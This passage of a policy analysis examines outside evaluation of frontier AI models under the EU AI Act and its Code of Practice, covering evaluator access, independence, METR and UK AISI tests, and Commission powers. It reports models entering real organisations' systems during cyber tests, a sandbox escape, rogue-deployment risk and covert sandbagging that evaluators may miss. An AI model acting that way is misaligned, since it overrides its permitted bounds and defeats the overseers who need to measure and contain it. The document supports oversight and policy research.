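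The third draft referred to failing to "identify" an assessor. Failing to "appoint" one is broader, because a provider might find a qualified evaluator, offer too little money or access, and then report that it could not make an appointment. The AI Office could challenge that as a poor search, but it would first have to learn what the provider had offered.

### An invented example

Suppose a company called Halden wants to release Halden 3 on Monday 22 March 2027. Halden 2 is already on sale, has completed the Code's risk assessment and has caused no known incidents, so it can serve as the reference model. Halden 3 is mainly an upgrade for programmers. It scores 81.3 on a test of general capability, against 81.0 for Halden 2. The company can show that this gain does not materially increase any of the four risks.

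| Systemic risk | Halden 2's score | Halden 3's score | Other relevant change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 42 | 42 | None | Exempt |
| Harmful manipulation | 37 | 35 | None | Exempt |
| Loss of control | 30 | 30 | Can work for days without supervision | Outside evaluation needed |
| Cyberattacks | 48 | 63 | Much better at finding software flaws | Outside evaluation needed |

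Higher scores mean more dangerous capability. Halden 3 fails the comparison on cyberattacks because its score is much higher. Its score on loss of control is unchanged, but long periods of unsupervised work create a new way for things to go wrong. If Halden 3's general score had risen by ten points, Halden would have struggled to claim an exemption for any of the four risks.

Halden holds a public call for evaluators for 20 business days, from Monday 11 January to Friday 5 February. It also writes straight away to every suitable organisation it knows. A cybersecurity laboratory applies, meets the criteria and signs a contract. It tests the model for another 20 business days, from Monday 15 February to Friday 12 March.

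No qualified evaluator applies to test the model for loss of control, and the two groups that Halden approached have no free staff. Halden can therefore rely on its own evaluation of that risk, but it has to account for the lack of an outside view, for example by accepting the model only with a wider safety margin. If it had opened the call on 8 March, two weeks before release, it could hardly have called the search early.

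Halden's Model Report then has to include several things:

- For cyberattacks, it includes any available report from the laboratory, within the limits of confidentiality, and explains why Halden chose it.
- For loss of control, it justifies the exemption by describing the search.
- For the other two risks, it sets out the comparison with Halden 2.

The AI Office should have the Model Report by the day of release. The Office may give a provider acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if the provider first sends an interim report. The Office receives the laboratory's available findings without having to ask, which the Act's documentation rules do not guarantee. The release does not need the Office's approval, and the laboratory cannot veto it.

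### Access after release

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 of the Code also requires providers to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the marketed version that is most capable in relation to the risk. Evaluators must also be able to see its chain of thought, where one exists, and test a version with the fewest safety measures. Testing that version helps them find out what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards.

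The provider can give access through an API, on its own premises or hardware, or by publishing the model's weights. It selects the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria, which can be stricter for the less protected version. It may not train its models on the evaluators' work without their express permission.

Evaluators also get some protection when they publish. A provider may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or endangering public safety. The provider may normally delay publication by at most 30 business days (about six weeks). The third draft set the limit at 30 days, and a target in the second draft allowed publication after 60 days' notice.

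Measure 3.5 has the same exemption for similarly safe models, but none for providers that fail to find an evaluator. After release, Halden would therefore have to offer evaluators access to test for both cyberattacks and loss of control, even though it had found nobody to test for loss of control beforehand. The offer would achieve little if no evaluator applied.

### Which requests the final text met

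Microsoft did not get its main request, because outside evaluation is still the default for signatories. It also failed to make outside model evaluation depend on a lack of internal expertise, so even the best internal team does not exempt a provider. The Code does set a similar condition for reviews of a company's security measures, which need independent outsiders only "if internal expertise is inadequate".

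Microsoft did better on the details. The final Code exempts providers that cannot appoint an evaluator, in broader terms than the second and third drafts did, and it avoids the phrase "non-restrictive access". But it still lists deep access to the model among the things evaluators may need, although Microsoft had asked for less emphasis on this. The Code also kept harmful manipulation on the list of mandatory risks. Microsoft had wanted it removed, which would have taken it out of outside testing in most cases.

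The chapter includes the default duty that Soder and Oueslati proposed. It also in effect adopts their four-week search period, setting it at 20 business days, where the third draft had suggested only two weeks. They had also wanted a failed search to be the only exemption and the AI Office to run an accreditation scheme for evaluators, but the chapter adopts neither proposal.

The former negotiators had some success. Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights and to society when they identify systemic risks, but a provider can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risks beyond the four on the mandatory list. External evaluators would then not assess risks to rights or society either.

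The Code also strengthens the role of internal checks. Signatories must assign responsibility for telling the board, or another independent body, whether their risk management is adequate. One way the Code recognises is to appoint a head of internal audit with a supporting team, much as Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. The Code requires external assurance about risk management only "as appropriate", so here it largely lets providers choose between internal and external checks.

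### Who signed, and what the others must show

By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. By signing, Microsoft accepted the duty about three months after asking for it to be optional. Google, which had opposed such a duty in 2023, also accepted it, as did Aleph Alpha.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter contains the whole rule on outside evaluators, so the rule still covers xAI, but the company has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

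Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer had signed by August 2025.

A provider that has not signed the Code must show the Commission what Freshfields calls "alternative adequate means" of complying with the Act. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a provider could compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information.

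Meta could therefore test a new model entirely with its own staff, and the AI Office could not object merely because Meta had not followed a voluntary code. But if most of Meta's competitors use outside evaluators, the Office can ask whether Meta's testing still reflects the state of the art, as Article 55 requires. The duties on new models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

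## What outside evaluators have been able to check, 2025–2026

By 2025 the largest developers routinely let outsiders test new models before release, mostly under private agreements. The record since then provides evidence on some earlier arguments for internal checks: that too few outsiders could do the work, that there were no agreed standards for it, that deep access would endanger trade secrets, and that a company's own staff know its models best.

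The evaluators that appear most often are METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California; Apollo Research, another independent group; and the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government. Anthropic has let METR publish several critical reviews, so Anthropic's faults are easier to list than its competitors'.

### Tests before release

One of the best-documented tests is METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out in September 2026. METR tested how well the model could do AI research, because a model that helps build its successors could speed up AI development beyond what people can manage. Anthropic gave METR 10 business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible (METR, 2026). In that time, METR ran a small number of tasks, including an open-ended research project and a restricted version of a public AI research contest.

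These tasks only supplemented the main evidence, much of which came from Anthropic. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. So an outside evaluation can consist largely of an expert reading the company's own figures. This is useful because an expert can see what can't be concluded from the figures, but it offers little protection if the figures are wrong.

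METR tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, in a similar way. METR (2026) reported a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers but judged the model unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic did not pay for either test. METR drafted each summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. The Code of Practice requires evaluators to reach their conclusions free from the provider's control. An evaluator that can refuse to sign off keeps some of that freedom, but the company's right to edit the text is in tension with the requirement.

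OpenAI had even more control over METR's 2025 report on GPT-5. METR disclosed at the time that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

Tests before release also miss what a company does with AI internally. METR tried to address this in early 2026 with a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used in their own work. xAI did not take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of "rogue deployment", in which agents start operating outside their developer's control.

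The table also lists two other tests. METR evaluated Mythos 5 and described the evaluation in June (METR, 2026). AISI ran cybersecurity tests on Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic reported this testing in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks.

| Model | Tester and subject | Timing | What the tester worked with | Published account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
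| GPT-5 | METR, on automated AI research and two other catastrophic risks | Before release | Its own tests and sensitive information from OpenAI | METR's report, with OpenAI's approval |
| Agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | METR, on rogue deployment | During internal use, over four weeks | Participation by all four companies | METR's report, with notes on redactions that mattered |
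| Claude Mythos 5 | METR, on AI research | Before release | API access and a little company information | METR's summary |
| Claude Opus 5 | AISI, on cyberattacks | Before release | Simulated networks | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR, on AI research | Before release, over 10 business days | API access, benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | METR's summary, which Anthropic could edit |
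| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR, on AI research | Before release | API access, a questionnaire and an interview | METR's summary, which Anthropic could edit |

Ten business days is half the time that is appropriate for most evaluations under the Code, and other evaluators have had less. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Apollo had roughly three days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the blog of the software vendor MindStudio, a weaker source than the paper.

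### What deeper access makes possible

Charnock and colleagues divide what a company can give an evaluator into access to the model, information about it, and time. They then combine the first two into three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends inputs and reads the outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal, such as yes-or-no statements about the company's own test results | A minor update or a model with low systemic risk |
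| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator can also see the probabilities behind the outputs and some internal activity, and train the model further on chosen data | Substantial, such as the methods behind the company's tests and the accuracy of its safety filters | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator can see all the internal activity and retrain the model more freely | Comprehensive, including full internal test reports and transcripts | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

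Black-box testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability, because one clear demonstration is enough, but it is much worse at showing that the ability is absent. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer. If a million users each ask the same model once, about 100 of them will get it.

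With grey-box access, an evaluator can calculate how likely the model is to write a particular dangerous answer without waiting for that answer to appear. A model may refuse to discuss a pathogen because it has no useful information or because its developer trained it to refuse. An evaluator who can train the model further can find out which by removing the refusals. With white-box access, evaluators can also look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity.

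Deeper access carries more risk for the company. A skilled outsider can work out some details of a model's size and design from its output probabilities alone, and a version that doesn't refuse requests would be useful to a criminal. Charnock and colleagues think companies can control these risks with the kinds of safeguards Casper, Ezell and colleagues described in 2024.

The researchers believe their access levels match three standards the Code gives for "appropriate" access: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes. If so, a company releasing a much stronger model should normally offer grey-box access to meet the state of the art. METR tested Mythos 5.2 through an API and judged it a substantial step forward. Matching the levels to the standards is the researchers' own interpretation, however, and the Code does not specify which kind of access goes with which standard.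 The requirement in AEF-1, a newer standard for outside evaluations, is hardly more precise: "sufficient technical access". Google's 2023 complaint that nobody had settled how much access testers should get is therefore still partly valid.

The levels also bundle access to a model with information about it, although the two can vary separately. METR had only black-box access to Mythos 5.1 but a good deal of information about it, so the test does not fit neatly into AL1 or AL2. For some questions, the information matters more. Studying a model's weights, for example, would not show an evaluator how much the model speeds up the company's research, because that evidence is in staff records, computing budgets and interviews.

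Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues, but a developer may keep changing the model during a longer test. METR recorded its observations on an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and Anthropic released the model nearly seven weeks later, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

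### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which argue that the danger from its models is low and give its evidence. Outsiders who check these reports act more like journal reviewers than testers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first of these, had both internal and external review. Two other Anthropic researchers reviewed it, as did METR, which saw an unredacted draft, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

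METR was more critical the following year. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as very low, relying partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey's sample was too small, its answer options too coarse and its framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that a model could speed up AI research to a dangerous degree well before it could do all the work.

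METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own later tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Saying only that METR agreed with Anthropic would leave out METR's view that Anthropic had failed to prove its case.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument, made in its Risk Report, that as of July there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR called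 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

This approval is likely to hold only for a short time, because Anthropic improves its models' capabilities with every release. Jurkovic and colleagues also described their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Even so, examples in that version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

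METR reviewed another section of the same report after a much deeper investigation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The public and private versions of the report differed here too. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was technically defensible, but "roughly two" would have told readers more, and only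 someone with access to the private version could have pointed that out.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The deeper investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on it, interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

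METR could not have reached this estimate with API access alone. The company held the best evidence but could share it with outside evaluators, who may interpret it differently.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR still could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the published assessment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

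Anthropic dealt with the trade-secret problem by showing METR the secrets and controlling what METR published. This is a reasonable compromise in principle, and METR at least had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings. But other experts cannot check METR's reasoning, so they have to trust its judgement much as they would otherwise have trusted Anthropic's.

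Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about new models, cited METR's estimate when he disputed Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic on biological weapons and tentatively on misalignment. Anthropic had released the model four days after METR published its findings. METR had no power to delay the release, though it had not called the risk high.

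Two months earlier, a lighter check had raised no such difficulty. In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 with stronger safeguards, Anthropic described METR's testing as consistent with its own view that the risk from automated research was low. That description may have been accurate, but "consistent with" could mean no more than that a short test found no evidence against that view.

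### Who found the problems first

METR's corrections to the risk reports are the clearest cases of outsiders noticing what insiders had missed or played down. A METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and found weaknesses in its internal monitoring, as METR (2026) describes in a June progress report.

AISI, which tests models for the UK government, gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published its report on 4 August 2026, and Anthropic published its own analysis in October.

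AISI had helped create the danger by deliberately leaving the exercise connected to the internet, then its standard practice. The model was also running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. AISI has since stopped connecting such tests to the internet by default.

Anthropic had found similar incidents a few days earlier. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in late July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. It found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' real systems. Anthropic therefore found these problems before outsiders did, but only after a competitor's accident prompted it to look. At least one of the incidents dated back to April.

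In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered a set that its search had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the set included a fourth incident, from January. METR did not find the incident, but Anthropic might not have found it either if it had not been preparing material for an outsider. Auditors in other fields have the same effect when a company puts its books in order before they arrive.

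Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no further cases that were as severe or worse. This kind of check depends on the developer's own staff and systems, and an outside evaluator would be very unlikely to complete it in a week or two.

OpenAI has comparable advantages. It reported that in a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also disclosed in Astra's system card that the model's "monitorability" had fallen, meaning that monitors have a harder time detecting bad behaviour from what the model does and writes. This also affects outside testing, because an evaluator who can see only a model's answers and reasoning has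 fewer other clues to fall back on.

The incidents at Anthropic also complicate the case for outside evaluators, because all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which The Next Web names as Irregular. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that left the test systems connected to the internet, while Claude had been told it was in a simulation. In 2023 companies worried that outside testers would leak their secrets, but they wrote much less about the possibility that a tester would run a dangerous model on a badly configured system. OpenAI also confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, so poor containment is not limited to Anthropic and its partner. These failures are a good reason to set security standards for everyone who runs such tests, including the companies' own employees.

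### Tests without a clear answer

Some evaluations were inconclusive. In June 2026 METR tried to find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities in AI research. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. METR concluded that it could not set an upper limit with those tasks. It needed harder ones, which take time to build.

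METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices in an open-ended project, and Anthropic had shared a little evidence that the model's progress was roughly on trend. The outside assessment therefore again relied on the company's information for what METR's tasks could not measure. In the model's system card, Anthropic accurately described METR's testing as consistent with its own conclusion but left out how uncertain METR was.

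OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so its findings apply to an earlier version rather than the released product. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This criticism is slightly overstated but mostly fair. OpenAI also cited red-teaming by other outsiders, but it organised that work and reported the result itself.

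A model might also hide its abilities on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to MindStudio, OpenAI acknowledged in Astra's system card that evaluators would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. Internal testers face this problem too, but outsiders with three days and no view of the model's internal activity are in a worse position, because white-box methods are among the few ways to look for an ability that a model does not show.

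### Who pays, and how many can do the work

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its eleven-week investigation, although Anthropic let it use models free of charge, which it did mostly to analyse data. This arrangement avoids the most obvious fault of the Gujarat audits, in which factories paid the people who measured their pollution. But someone else has to pay the evaluators' salaries, and the company still decides whether to invite them back.

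SE Gyges, a newsletter writer, thinks it is a mistake to focus on money. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replied that METR was not independent enough, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic could not take away.

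METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside if it followed the independence rules for accountants. The Code's definition of independence covers financial, operational and management ties but does not mention friendships.

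The reviews METR published in October and November are the best evidence against the charge that evaluators lack independence. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence, questioned whether the company had crossed its own threshold and drew attention to its redactions. Auditors who wanted only to please their host would have left most of that out. It is impossible to know whether auditors with no ties to Anthropic would have been harsher, but METR's reviews were nothing like the favourable readings auditors reported in Gujarat.

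The same reviews support Gyges's argument about authority. Anthropic could veto one review and redact the evidence in another. It can also end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. However, Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms for future work after Anthropic announced changes to how it deals with independent evaluators.

Gyges also makes a strong point about staffing. A team of two and a half people needed eleven weeks to study one question at one company. The same few evaluators test several developers' models, and each covers only some of the risks. For example, METR's tests of the Mythos models concentrated on AI research, and an evaluator who is good at that may be little help with pathogens. Microsoft's argument about the shortage of evaluators has therefore held up better than its 2023 claim that a duty to use them would be unworkable. Outside testing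 has become normal for some of the largest developers, but much of it is hurried.

### Proposed grades for audits

When a company announces that outsiders have tested its model, readers cannot easily tell a three-day test from an eleven-week investigation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show the difference. At AAL-1, the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions and uses models internally. At AAL-4, the highest level, they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

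Brundage and colleagues rate the best practice of early 2026 as AAL-1. They want every frontier developer to reach at least that level, and the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They do not think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are feasible yet. METR's later work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and company-wide data, but it covered only one question and still relied on Anthropic for the records.

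The grades measure how much confidence an audit can support. Brundage and colleagues propose separate rules on independence, which are stricter than the Code's in several respects. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people moving between the industry and auditing, in either direction, would have to observe a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also want an urgent search for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They propose a non-profit body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

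Waiting periods would be hard on such a small field, and a rule that covered moves in both directions might discourage people from becoming auditors. Disclosure is much less burdensome, and METR's note about its social ties suggests that evaluators can do it now.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably benefit if audits became more common. Two contributors, Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood, also worked on the paper that proposed the access levels, so the two proposals are not fully independent support for each other. Neither grading system has been tested much. Their most immediate use may be in describing outside tests, since a system card that gave the level of access and assurance for each test would be far more informative than one that said only "external testing".

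### Testing by government institutes

Government institutes are a third kind of evaluator, alongside a company's own staff and private evaluators. UK AISI has evaluated frontier models since November 2023 in areas that matter for national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models before release. Both institutes are publicly funded, so neither depends on developers' fees.

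Public funding seems to make evaluators more candid. AISI published a report on the Mythos 5 incident even though its own test set-up had contributed to the incident and the report embarrassed both AISI and Anthropic. A private evaluator that wanted more work from Anthropic would have had a stronger reason not to publish, though METR's record suggests some would have published anyway. But a government institute may have other loyalties, such as to ministers who want AI companies to invest in the country.

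But both institutes depend on the developers' cooperation. OpenAI and other companies "allow" them to test models, as Transformer puts it, so the companies largely control when a test starts and which version it covers. AISI had the skills and a good reason to examine GPT-5.5's final safeguards, but OpenAI released the model without that check.

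## Experts appointed by the European Commission, 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose AI model, appoint its own experts to evaluate it, and fine a provider that refuses.

### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Commission's most obvious source of experts is the scientific panel, up to 60 people who advise the AI Office. *Article 68* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires each member to have expertise in AI, be independent of any provider of AI systems or GPAI models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. This independence requirement is stricter than the one in the Code of Practice, which covers only ties to the provider under evaluation and companies connected to it.

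*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members, during their two-year term, from working for a provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. A job or contract that ended before the term began does not disqualify them. Members must declare their interests, including relevant interests of close family members, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations.

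That leaves room for people with industry experience. The European Commission named 60 members, including Miles Brundage, lead author of the proposed audit grades, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research. The nationality rule restricts membership more. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, so a full panel has at most 12 places for everyone else, including Americans and Britons.

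The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may send one to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the systemic-risk tier. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. A majority of all members must approve it, which means 31 votes on a full panel. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert.

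Thirty-one votes are hard to collect quickly from people who mostly have university jobs. The panel's rules of procedure can provide for a silence procedure, which would help by counting members who do not object as agreeing.

Besides issuing warnings, the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but it cannot compel a provider to do anything. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that a third of the members must authorise such a request and that the AI Office may refuse it. The Office must consider whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and take account of trade secrets.

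### When the Commission can demand an evaluation

| Power | Who uses it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert, Article 90 | Scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier |
| Request for documents or information, Article 91 | Commission | It needs them to assess compliance, or the panel needs them for its work and the AI Office agrees |
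| Evaluation to check compliance, Article 92(1)(a) | AI Office, for any GPAI model | The information from Article 91 is insufficient |
| Evaluation to investigate risk, Article 92(1)(b) | AI Office, for GPAI models with systemic risk | It is investigating systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert |

In 2023 Google wanted access to proprietary systems to be a last resort. The rule on compliance checks, unlike the rule on systemic risk, comes fairly close to that, because the Office has to request documents first. The words "in particular" in the systemic risk rule mean that the Office can investigate a risk without waiting for an alert from the panel.

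*Article 92* of the AI Act requires the AI Office to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before an evaluation, but the Office does not need the Board's approval. Before demanding access to a model, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal testing and safeguards. If the Commission demands access, it must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The Commission can carry out the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, who must meet the criteria for the scientific panel even if they are not members of it.

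The Act does not require the Commission to evaluate any model, before or after release, so a provider that never arouses suspicion may never have its models checked by a Commission-appointed expert.

### Access up to the model's weights

Article 92 mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording left much open to dispute, and the Commission filled in the details with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August.

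Under Article 2 of the regulation, access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may extend to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Outside evaluators have rarely had this kind of white-box access. The Commission must choose access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, and it can set minimum standards for speed and performance. Without such standards, a provider could comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing.

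The Commission may also require the provider to turn off any logging that could track the evaluators, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A provider that can read the test questions in its logs could guess what worries the regulator, or train the model to do well on those questions.

Logs are also useful, as when Anthropic found its escaped agents by searching transcripts of its own tests. If the provider's logging is turned off, the experts will need to keep good records themselves, particularly when they test a model with its safeguards removed.

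The regulation provides less access to information about the company. Neither it nor Article 92 gives the experts a right to interview employees. METR needed both interviews and internal company data for its longest investigation of Anthropic. The Commission can request some of this information in writing under Article 91 or raise it in a structured dialogue, but written answers from a company's lawyers are much less useful than interviews with its engineers.

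### Which ties the Commission weighs

When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, Article 3 of the regulation requires it to take several things into account:

- ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources that the expert shares with a provider;
- contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months;
- earlier appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission.

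The regulation is a clear improvement on the 2023 American wording, "sufficiently" independent, because it specifies which ties matter and makes a public body responsible for judging independence. It also covers a case that the old rule for notified bodies might have missed, in which a testing company and a provider share an investor.

Earlier work for the Commission is an odd item on the list, since it is not a tie to a provider. The regulation doesn't specify whether it counts against experts who have come to depend on the Commission for income, or in favour of those who have already passed the test.

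Each expert must make the same kind of declaration of interest as panel members. Panel members' declarations are public, but the regulation does not clearly require the Commission to publish those of other experts. Experts must also remain independent throughout the appointment, keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper information security, which the Commission must assess before appointing them. The confidentiality and security requirements partly address the companies' old worry about trade secrets.

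A provider can submit "reasoned observations" if it thinks an expert fails the criteria, but it has no veto. The Commission may dismiss an expert over such an objection only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the failure. (The dismissal clause cites the wrong paragraph for these objections, apparently a drafting error.) The Commission may also dismiss an expert for handling confidential information poorly, or if a change of circumstances puts the expert's independence in serious doubt. In each case the wording is "may", so the Commission could keep the expert.

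Under Article 4, the Commission rather than the provider chooses the experts, and it can do so in three ways. It can publish a call for applications and build a standing list from the replies, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use a procurement procedure under the EU's financial rules.

### A contract from nine months ago

In a hypothetical case, the invented company Halden starts selling its model Halden 3 in March 2027 without an outside test for loss of control. The scientific panel issues an alert in June 2027, and the AI Office decides to evaluate the model. The best candidate to run the evaluation is Larkfield, a small testing company that knows this risk well. Nine months earlier, Larkfield finished a paid test for another developer, Corvane.

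The contract is within the 12-month period, and the regulation covers contracts with any provider, so the Commission has to consider it, but it doesn't have to reject Larkfield. If the Corvane test brought in 5% of Larkfield's income and no further work is planned, the Commission could reasonably find Larkfield independent. If Corvane supplied 60% of Larkfield's income and the two are discussing another contract, the Commission should probably appoint someone else.

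The bias could also work against Halden, because a testing company that hoped for more work from Corvane, Halden's competitor, might judge Halden too harshly. Halden would no doubt raise this objection, but it would probably fail, because a finished contract that Larkfield has declared hardly proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the company lacks independence.

Even if Halden itself had been the customer, the contract would still be only a factor to weigh, though the Commission seems very unlikely to accept it. If the Corvane contract had ended 15 months earlier, the Commission could still consider it, because the regulation sets 12 months as a minimum.

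An automatic bar would be simpler, but it would exclude many of the people best able to do the work. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). Refusing payment might not exempt an evaluator, because the regulation refers to contracts, not money. METR took no fee for its long investigation of Anthropic, but the two presumably had some agreement on access and confidentiality. A strict 12-month bar could therefore exclude an evaluator that had examined a model closely without pay.

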